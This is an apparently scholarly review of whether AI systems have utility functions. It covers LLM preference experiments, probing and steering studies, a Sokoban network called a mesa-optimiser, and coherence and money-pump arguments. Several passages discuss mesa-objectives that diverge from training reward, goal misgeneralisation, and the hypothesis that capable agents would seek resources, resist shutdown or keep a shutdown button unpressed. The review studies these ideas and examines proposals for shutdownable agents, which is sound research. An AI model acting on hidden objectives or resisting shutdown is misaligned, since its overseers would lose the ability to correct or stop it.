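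Neither outcomes with higher utilities nor letting the models reason before writing reliably improved their essays. Checks on mathematics, programming and general knowledge also found no reliable advantage. A high-ranked outcome might be saving 1,000 people and a low-ranked one saving a single person, so the result isn't only about strange preferences between nationalities.

The test could still have missed a small effect. The judges declared a tie in 54 per cent of the comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes. Among the 10 per cent of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3 per cent of the time, although the win rate didn't rise steadily with the gap. A model might also value an outcome but doubt that any sponsor would really fund it. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that they didn't test the most capable models.

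The results for harmful outcomes are harder to interpret. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before comparing the work. The remaining texts were still worse than those written with no outcome at stake, so the outcome did affect the models' work. But the models may have learned to help less with certain causes, which could explain the worse texts even if they have no general tendency to try harder for outcomes they rank higher.

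Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings are not desires that motivate the models. The evidence supports this for the quality of the work they tested, but preferences could still affect what a model chooses, even if they don't affect how hard it works.

### Preferences that affect other choices

Other studies have found that stated preferences do predict some behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined models' preferences between entities. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, these preferences predicted the models' donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advising someone where to donate is closer to stating a preference than writing a better essay is.

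Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that a model's preferences can predict its choices even when the user asks it to choose at random. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, the user said that a group of friends couldn't decide between two of the activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

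The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could consult a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and to 0.14 when it could toss a virtual coin. The clock would have been random enough if the model had decided in advance how to use it, but the model often made up the rule after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between a mountain climb, which it had rated 73, and a nightclub, rated 20.5. In one conversation it decided that an even number meant the mountain, and chose the mountain. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule and chose the mountain again.

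This is better evidence than another set of forced choices, because the ratings predicted behaviour in a task where they should have had no influence. But the ratings may not measure the model's own preferences. Betley and colleagues also asked how good each activity would be for the user, and the answers were closely correlated with the ratings. The ratings usually explained the picks better than these answers did, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the models were trying to help the user. The effect also varied between models, and two versions of Claude showed no bias when they used the most reasoning.

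In an exploratory experiment, the same researchers found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. The results may differ because the transfer itself benefits the recipient, whereas a better essay brings about the preferred outcome only if it wins a competition and a sponsor keeps a promise. A study that used the same models and outcomes in both tasks could test this.

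*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses questions to estimate how much models care about their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then uses these estimates to predict the final round of each game the models play, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the outcomes most consistently for the models' own payoffs. Poor planning for later rounds can't explain this, so either the preferences or the way the models act on them must differ between the questions and the games.

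### How far the utility function reaches

The forced-choice results support treating utility as more than notation. A utility function fits the choices of small models less well than those of large ones, so the description can fail, and it predicts comparisons that the researchers left out when fitting it. For questions of this type, utility is a useful idealisation of how large models answer.

A utility function becomes less useful if we have to fit a new one whenever we change the type of question. One function might describe GPT-4o's forced choices between countries, another its choices when it can answer "No preference", and a third how hard it works. We could combine them by treating the format of the question as part of the outcome, but the combined function would make no prediction about the next format. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether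 one utility function measured in dollars can reproduce models' numerical judgements about a person's preferences. The judgements failed the test, but the paper similarly notes that a pass would have applied only to the items and questions tested.

The evidence for utility as a mechanism is weaker. A model could give consistent answers by computing a utility for each outcome, by comparing the two descriptions directly, or by predicting what a thoughtful person would say. The null result on writing counts against the idea that one quantity drives everything a model does, but a quantity inside the model could still drive its answers to forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues report that they could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and that the predictions were better for larger models. We would expect this if the model uses such a quantity to choose, but also if it only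 represents how good people consider each outcome to be.

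## Do trained networks contain a quantity that works as a utility?

We can't infer what a network computes when it chooses just from the reward engineers used to train it, so researchers have studied what happens inside networks. In a small network that plays a puzzle game, they found plans and a way of choosing between them. In language models, they found patterns of activity that predict choices, and in some models, altering these patterns changes the choices. It is less clear whether any of these networks ordinarily chooses by comparing one quantity across its options.

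### Reward as a training signal

Reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. A network could learn to behave well without representing the reward, just as the crow learned where to fish without storing values.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so we shouldn't assume a trained agent wants reward. Suppose a robot gets a point for each can it puts in a bin. Training might produce a robot that wants cans in bins, one that wants clean floors, or one with a set of habits and no goal. The robot would learn to pursue points only if thinking about points had helped it earn them. Turner's argument is theoretical, and it doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a system that understands how it is scored might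 well earn more by thinking about the score.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described another possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a network that scores well, and that network might itself run a search, ranking possible actions by a learned objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, though nobody had an example at the time. Its objective might match the reward during training but differ from it in other situations.

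Researchers could test part of this by watching behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had learned something other than "get the coin", but "run right" could be either a goal or a habit, and we have to look inside the network to tell which.

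### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until they all sit on targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in search or model of the rules. The network received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

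The network seems to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's internal activity predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, and that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Bush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the network plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

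Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, high numbers mark the future path of a box or the player. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the network will push it right.

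Suppose a box is a few squares to the left of a target. The network starts one stretch of path at the box and another at the target, and extends both until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, and if a stretch of path runs into a wall, these numbers spread back along the path and erase it, so another route can form. When two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active in a level where they were equally good. The table gives the results of other changes to the network.

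| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase earlier information from all 59 path channels | Solve rate falls by 57.6% |
| Erase it from 37 path channels chosen at random | Solve rate falls by 41.3% |
| Erase it from the 37 other channels | Solve rate falls by 10.5% |
| Edit the box-movement channels to indicate a different move | The edit changes the move as intended 86.3% of the time |
| Edit the channels that hold the next action | The edit changes the move as intended about 99% of the time |

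The path channels therefore help cause the network's moves, but they represent a plan, which is different from a utility. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in these channels to a Q function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Targets produce positive numbers, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network chooses the strongest route.

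The comparison fails for the penalty on each step. The values of a six-step route and a ten-step route should differ by 0.4, but the numbers in the path channels don't get smaller as a route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route without scoring its length, because the shorter route's two ends meet sooner and the first complete route can suppress the other. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes.

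The network produces an explicit estimate of future reward, which the training algorithm used. A separate output chooses the moves, so overwriting the estimate in the trained network wouldn't change them. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably calculates the estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate depends on the plan, whereas AlphaZero's choice of move depends on its estimates of value.

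They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. There is good evidence that it learned to search for routes, and they found similar mechanisms in four other networks of the same design. The evidence that it has an objective of its own is weaker. The goal of putting boxes on targets seems to be built into where its plans begin and end, and nobody has found that it gives each finished position a number and compares those numbers. The difference they found between its preferences and the reward is also harmless, unlike those that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

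### A direction that predicts preferences

Inside a language model, each token has a list of thousands of numbers at each layer of the network, called its activations. A linear probe is a formula that tries to read some piece of information from them. Suppose there were only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe gave them weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Its score would be

0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3.

Researchers can also steer the model by pushing its activations in the direction given by the weights. Adding twice the weights would change the activations to 4 and 0.6 and raise the score to 1.88. A push in this direction always raises the score, but we want to know whether it also changes the model's behaviour.

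Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks from a set of 6,000, let it choose which to do, and fitted utilities to its choices. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of the user's message. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its scores correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.87 and with Qwen's at 0.94.

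When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. This suggests that the probe wasn't just recognising topics and learning, for example, that a model generally prefers stories to requests for help with fraud. The scores also changed when a model's preferences changed but the task didn't. In one test, the model read two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed only in whether one sentence expressed love of a subject or boredom with it. Comparing the probe's scores across the two versions ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. This partly answers the worry that such a probe only detects how good people would consider each outcome.

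In Gemma, the researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the other's. When the change was 6 per cent of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time. Swapping the addition and subtraction reduced this to about 1 per cent, and a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose 6 per cent after seeing some of the results, but the effect is too large to be explained by that choice.

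The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, but steering Qwen at a similar strength changed its choices by only 6 percentage points at most. Steering up to 40 times more strongly never changed them by more than 17 points. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen's design may require a different method of steering. Still, the result shows that a direction can predict choices very well without giving researchers a way to control them.

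### A direction for being on the right track

A model might also track how well its current work is going, which would be closer to a value function than to a utility for each task. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for this in Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. Once the player knows the rule, writing the dash makes success much more likely. The value axis is the difference between the average activations before and after this point. On new rules, a random token from after the point scored higher on the axis than a random token from before it more than 95 per cent of the time.

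The axis also predicted and changed how the model worked on other problems. In mathematics, the model's score on the axis fell sharply just before it wrote something like "Wait" and reconsidered. Steering towards high value made the model reconsider less often, and steering towards low value had the opposite effect. In coding, high value led to fewer comments and low value to long, rambling ones.

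The researchers then trained 50 versions of the model, each to prefer a different word. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The models picked the intended word from a short list 27 per cent of the time before training and 88 per cent afterwards. The researchers also inserted each word on the list as the model's answer and measured that word's score on the value axis. The intended word scored highest in 21 per cent of trials before training and 36 per cent afterwards.

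DPO doesn't target this axis, so the increase suggests that learning to prefer a word also makes a model more confident after using it. The effect spread to programming, where models wrote fewer comments when the researchers told them to use their preferred word in names. But the axis can't explain most of the choices. A model that always picked the word with the highest score would have picked the preferred word 36 per cent of the time, while the trained models picked it 88 per cent of the time.

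Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Steering one of the options in the user's message along the value axis didn't make the model pick it more often. Steering along a second axis, based on the difference between paragraphs before and after the first +1, raised the rate slightly, from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the value axis as the model's confidence in its own course of action, not as how desirable an option is. The axis helps determine whether the model carries on, but apparently not which option it picks.

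### Choices that follow a hidden state

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a steered state can affect a choice made after the steering stops. They built a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is, from passages depicting states such as serenity and dread. A model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and described every visit. They steered the model during its visits to one zone, switched the steering off, and asked it which zone to continue in.

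Positive steering made the descriptions more cheerful, so the model might have chosen a zone only because its description was nicer. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser used descriptions written without steering, and steered the model only while it reprocessed the text about one zone. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and uses them to produce later tokens. The words were the same in every condition, and only the contents of the cache differed.

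Berg and Kaiser measured the effect as a change in the logarithm of the ratio of the two zones' probabilities. If the two zones were the only possible answers, a change from 0 to 1 on this scale would raise the probability of choosing the steered zone from 50 to 73 per cent. In five of the seven models they tested, positive steering shifted the choice towards the steered zone, negative steering shifted it away, and stronger steering generally had more effect. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, although Gemma had responded strongly when Gilg and colleagues steered the text of its options. When Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the models would rather avoid and combined the two sets of answers, the valence direction had more effect in all seven models than any of 24 random directions.

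OLMo-2-32B's developers published versions from several stages of training, which makes it possible to see when this behaviour appears. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It was still small after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reached about its final size after DPO. A last stage of reinforcement learning reduced it slightly. The valence direction hardly changed between stages, so DPO seems to have taught the model to act on something it already represented. This fits Turner's view of training but isn't a direct test of it, because DPO doesn't give the model a separate reward at each step.

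In another experiment, OLMo could use a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its activity. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and 7 per cent under random steering. But it didn't seek positive steering. After experiencing positive steering, the model used another tool to restore it in 13.5 per cent of conversations, not reliably different from the 10 per cent in conversations without steering. This is hard to reconcile with a utility function that simply ranks futures by the model's own valence. Negative steering also changes what the model writes, so it may have cleared the adjustment simply in response to its own gloomy text.

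The valence doesn't seem to attach to the model itself. Steering descriptions of visits by a person called Maya changed the model's choice about as much as steering descriptions of its own visits did. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steered state becomes mainly a value of the zone, which affects the choice of anyone the model is asked about.

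### What probing and steering can establish

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about preferences, but not that the model uses it. Steering shows that changing the activations in a certain direction can change the choice. This doesn't show that the model normally chooses by comparing the options' values along that direction.

If a model chose by comparing scores, the effect of steering should depend on how far apart the scores already were. Suppose task A scores 2 points more than task B. Adding 1 point to B should leave A ahead, adding 2 should make the model indifferent, and adding the same amount to both should not affect the choice. Raising one task's score should also have the same effect as lowering the other's by the same amount.

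Gemma doesn't fit the simplest version of this. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's score could make the model reject it every time, but raising the score made the model choose it only slightly more often. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase. That is plausible, and steering tasks that Gemma values less could test it. They did find that the two effects were nearly equal when at least one task was harmful.

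They also removed the direction from Gemma's activations. If the model relied on it to compare tasks, many choices should have changed, but 98 to 99 per cent stayed the same. Gemma may carry the same information in other directions, since new probes could still predict its preferences after the removal. Or the direction may be able to influence choices but normally contribute little. Removing a random direction had more effect, changing between 4 and 25 per cent of choices, although one random direction out of 5,376 dimensions should matter very little. Until someone explains this, the removal experiment is hard to interpret. The case for the Sokoban network is better, because editing the path channels redirected the player and erasing them made the network much worse at the game.

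Another method is to copy activations that the model produced without steering. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one message into the other. This reversed the model's choice in 57 per cent of cases. Gemma evidently uses something stored at that point, but it may be the decision itself, such as "do the first task", rather than the values that led to it. The same problem arose with the neurons that encode a monkey's chosen juice.

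### One utility or several?

Gemma ranks tasks differently depending on the role it plays. Gilg and colleagues told it to adopt personas, including a mathematician who loves proofs, a slacker and a sadist. The sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant, so a utility function fitted to the assistant would predict the sadist's preferences slightly worse than chance.

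These characters seem to share part of a mechanism. When the model played the sadist, the probe trained on the assistant's choices had a correlation of +0.24 with the sadist's utilities. The researchers also gave the model harmful and harmless requests along with answers that fulfilled them. The harmless versions scored 4.52 points higher on average for the assistant, whereas the harmful versions scored 1.15 points higher for the sadist. The assistant's direction could also steer all six of the other characters, raising the average probability of choosing the steered task from about 5 to 95 per cent. It could make the sadist choose a helpful task, so it doesn't just make the model follow its instructions more closely, which would have pushed the sadist towards harm.

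But the sharing is incomplete. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the sadist's utilities, and in Qwen the gap between harmless and harmful requests narrowed without reversing. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in the prompt, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the new character's utilities. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, however, a similar probe transferred to characters trained into the weights. We don't yet know whether the difference comes from the models, the characters or the training.

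Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single agent with its own fixed preferences behind all the characters, and found none. When they applied a probe trained on one character to another, its errors tended to lean towards the preferences of the character it was trained on, with no particular bias towards the assistant's. The results fit a partly shared representation of how good something is for the character the model is currently playing. We can describe this with a utility function that depends on both the character and the task. Unlike a function refitted to each new character, it can be tested, because it implies that a probe trained on some characters should predict the preferences of others.

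Even a model playing one character may have several such quantities. Steering an option along Gemma's preference direction makes the model choose that option. The value axis in Qwen3-8B doesn't have this effect, though it does affect whether the model persists with its work. The studies used different models and methods, so we can't tell how far the value axis, the preference direction and the valence direction overlap. Some overlap is plausible because, according to Berg and Kaiser, a 2026 study by Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov found that a direction based on rewarded and punished behaviour matched positive and negative emotion concepts and also tracked progress towards a goal. Researchers could test for overlap by finding all three directions in one model and checking whether steering along each has the same effects on persistence, choice of task and choice of zone.

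## Do exploitation and competition push agents towards utility maximisation?

It is unclear whether any of today's networks chooses by comparing utilities, but some writers on AI safety argue that more capable systems will have to act as if they did. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a version of this coherence argument in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. It has three steps:

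1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it values for nothing.
2. Highly capable agents will avoid such losses.
3. Highly capable agents will therefore choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

Supporters often add that such agents would seek resources and resist shutdown. The threat of loss is a good reason to avoid circular preferences, but it doesn't force an agent to have a utility function.

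### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, as in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). It has an apple and ten coins, and will pay a coin to swap its fruit for one it prefers. A trader sells it a quince for the apple and a coin, then a pear for the quince and a coin, then the apple for the pear and a coin. The agent now has its apple back and seven coins, and after two more rounds it has the apple and one coin.

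Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that an available alternative was better in at least one way the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

The pump works only if the agent's preferences stay the same throughout and concern nothing but fruit and money. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions travellers who pay to go to Paris and then pay to come back. They haven't wasted their money, because they wanted the trip.

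This pump also works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose refusing an offer ends the trading. Once the agent has the quince, it can foresee that accepting the pear will lead it to buy back the apple. It prefers the quince to the apple, so it refuses the pear, having paid one coin for a swap it wanted.

In 2020 the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that catches agents with foresight. In a version with fruit, the agent faces up to three choices:

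1. Pay a coin for an apple and leave, or go on.
2. Take a pear for free and leave, or go on.
3. Take an apple or a quince for free.

The agent would take the quince at the third choice, so it would take the pear at the second. The first choice is therefore between a pear and an apple that costs a coin, and the agent pays for the apple. It could have had the apple for free by going on twice.

### What the theorems prove

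Money pumps count against circular preferences, but the coherence argument has to show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examined the theorems usually cited for this claim and found none that proves it.

| Theorem or argument | What it shows | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | It doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to losses |
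| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It covers neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

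Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who overlooked completeness and so treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked all options. If an agent prefers apples to pears but can't compare either with quinces, its preferences have no cycles, but they don't rank all three fruits. Gustafsson defended all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a 2022 book, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

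Rohin Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can always name the most it would pay, or the least it would accept, to move from one state of the world to another. If nobody can pump money out of it, and it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, then it must demand payment to move from Z to X. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent can always name a price. By the end, they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left an assumption unstated.

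### Gaps and ties

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though, given two options, it has to do something. Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If the extra dollar makes no difference, you have what he calls a preferential gap. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) argues that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life.

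You prefer the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and have no preference between the album (B) and either of them. No utility function over the three items fits these preferences, because B would need the same number as both A+ and A, but A+ must have a higher number than A.

With these preferences, you might swap A+ for B and then B for A, which would leave you a dollar worse off. If you tossed a coin whenever you had no preference, this would happen a quarter of the time. But you can refuse either swap without acting against a preference, whereas the agent with circular preferences cannot.

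Thornley proposes never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down, a rule that removes the danger. After giving up A+ for B, you would refuse A and keep the album.

The rule never requires you to act against your preferences, provided that your strict preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming and you can predict your own later choices. Suppose you turn down A+ in order to choose between X and Y. At least one of them, say X, is not worse than A+, since otherwise you would have taken A+. If Y is worse than A+, the rule requires you to take X. This would go against your preferences only if X were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, X would also be worse than A+, which it isn't.

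An agent that follows this rule needs a memory, because it will refuse the egg if it gave up A+ to get the album but may accept the egg if it has always owned the album. A utility function over histories could fit this behaviour, as it could any other, but a ranking of the three items could not.

### Petersen's version

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans and discards any that is worse than another available plan, along with any that it considers as good as a discarded one. It may follow any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The agent's preferences needn't be transitive, as long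 as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

The rule can still restrict choices between options that the agent can't compare. Suppose you give up A+ for the album, believing that this is your last choice, and someone then offers you the egg. Under the rule, you must refuse it, although you have no preference between the egg and the album. Petersen calls this trammelling and asks whether enough unexpected offers could close every gap in an agent's preferences.

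He shows that they can't if the options divide into classes where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The agent can then still choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are classes. If eggs and albums formed two such classes, it could still choose either the best egg or the best album. But most everyday gaps don't divide the options this neatly. If the agent prefers an egg with a million dollars to the album, it can compare the album with some egg options but not others.

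The guarantee is better suited to designed gaps in preferences. Thornley has proposed building AI systems that have preferences between futures of the same length but none between futures in which people shut the system down at different times. Such a system should have no reason to give anything up to keep running. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), he and his colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds to behave roughly this way.

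### Would the gaps close?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once argued that incomplete preferences could be stable, but Nate Soares changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them. They picture it as two people who share pizzas and can each veto a swap. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

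| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they expect 100 offers of the first kind and 200 of the second. They could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his only if a coin tossed at the start lands heads. On average, 100 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 100 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. John loses 100 from the first change and gains 200 from the second, while David gains 200 from the first and loses 100 from the second, so both end up 100 better off. Without the coin toss, David would give up 200 anchovy pizzas and gain nothing overall.

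After the toss, a utility function fits the pair's choices. If the coin lands heads, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If it lands tails, they rank both anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom, and the two can have the same utility.

Whether an agent with gaps must prefer the contract to the vetoes depends on an unsettled question about gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and then someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, you have no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box gives you the same chances of an egg or an album as the right one, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you should prefer the left box. If they are right, the pair should prefer the pizza contract, which has the same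 structure. Each swap exchanges toppings that the pair can't compare, while the overall chances shift from mushroom to pepperoni.

But the pair could also stop using vetoes. An agent following Petersen's rule would accept anchovy for mushroom if it expected to swap the anchovy for pepperoni later, so it could get the benefit without filling the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge another oddity in their model, which is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

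Wentworth replied that an agent following Petersen's rule settles on a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen likened the agent to a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might have chosen the water, and may do so next time. Any single run of any agent fits some utility function, so Wentworth's point is weak as a claim about utility maximisation in general.

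It is more worrying for shutdown, where a single run could do harm. An agent committed to a plan in which it stays on might prevent people from pressing the button. Wentworth eventually framed the question as whether the agent would spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed. Petersen expected Thornley's other requirements to prevent this, but hadn't yet proved that his own rule works together with them.

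### A force, not a proof

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks we shouldn't expect a proof. Shah had argued that we can't infer anything about behaviour from coherence, since some utility function fits even a robot that twitches at random. Grace replies that coherence also depends on what an agent wants. If the robot has preferences that its twitching doesn't serve, and can notice and correct the mismatch, its behaviour will change even though a utility function already fitted the twitching.

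In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less access than it originally had for $5. If the assistant cares about gym access and money and is weighing them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, even though we could invent a utility function that favours this sequence.

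Grace describes three ways this pressure could operate. An agent might reform itself, its designers or its training might make it more coherent, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the resulting preferences to resemble the original ones. An agent that will buy a red ball for 15 blue ones and sell it for ten loses five blue balls each time it does both. It is more likely to settle on a price of about 12 than to develop a taste for that exact series of trades. It then wastes less and so pursues its goals more effectively.

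Exploitation and competition may push agents only weakly towards utility maximisation. AI Impacts says that to reform itself, an agent must detect an inconsistency in its preferences, face a large enough risk of loss, be motivated by that risk and be able to alter its preferences. Grace notes that people still violate expected utility in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Larger language models give fewer circular answers than smaller ones, as we would expect under such pressure, but they may instead have learned common opinion more accurately.

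Grace's reply rebuts the claim that coherence can't affect behaviour. But it starts with an agent that already has something like preferences, so it can't show that an AI system will have goals in the first place.

### Is immunity worth the cost?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects the coherence argument but keeps a weaker version of it. He begins with the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, so an agent can violate continuity without being open to the usual kind of money pump.

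This is compatible with some safety proposals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a robot for which obeying an instruction to shut down is worth infinitely more than evading it. The robot's utility is a list of numbers compared in dictionary order, like the ranking that puts safety before speed. The threat of a sure loss gives such a robot no reason to compare outcomes differently.

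Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid every possible money pump. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a board made up of the three has circular preferences. Companies presumably keep voting because nobody exploits this much, or because voting has other advantages.

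Someone could exploit an AI system in this way only if they knew its preferences, wanted to take advantage of them and had the right goods to offer. Fraud or threats might be easier, and consistent preferences don't protect against them. Consistency also has a downside, since checking fine-grained preferences against the axioms takes computing power that the system could use for something else, such as understanding the stock market.

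A system might even have a reason not to make its successor consistent. Suppose our agent with circular preferences over fruit builds a successor that differs only in preferring apples to quinces. The successor will pay to swap a quince for an apple, which the original agent would consider a waste.

Bales concludes that exploitation probably pushes AI systems towards something closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. This conclusion is more plausible than the original argument but much less precise, since it is compatible with a system that handles money consistently and is inconsistent about everything else.

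### What success would establish

Even if the coherence argument worked, it would show only that a utility function fits an agent's choices. Bales limits his discussion to whether AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. Competition penalises agents for their losses, however they make their decisions, so it has the same effect on an agent that calculates utilities as on one that makes the same choices in another way. For example, an agent with a fixed preference between each pair of ten fruits could remove any cycles among its 45 preferences by reversing some of them, without giving a number to any fruit.

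This would be harder to do for gambles, because no finite list covers them all. An agent that chose consistently among gambles it had never encountered would need some general procedure. Calculating expected utility is an obvious candidate, but the agent could also compare gambles directly and add up the differences, just as a crow can compare foods one feature at a time and still choose the one with the higher total value. Pressure to be consistent over a wide range of new choices is therefore some evidence that an agent calculates something internally, but not evidence of which quantity it calculates.

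The argument also leaves open what the utility function would be about. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a trading system that does what a profit maximiser would do when that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. The system maximises a utility function over its own actions, and passes up illegal profits because it doesn't value them.

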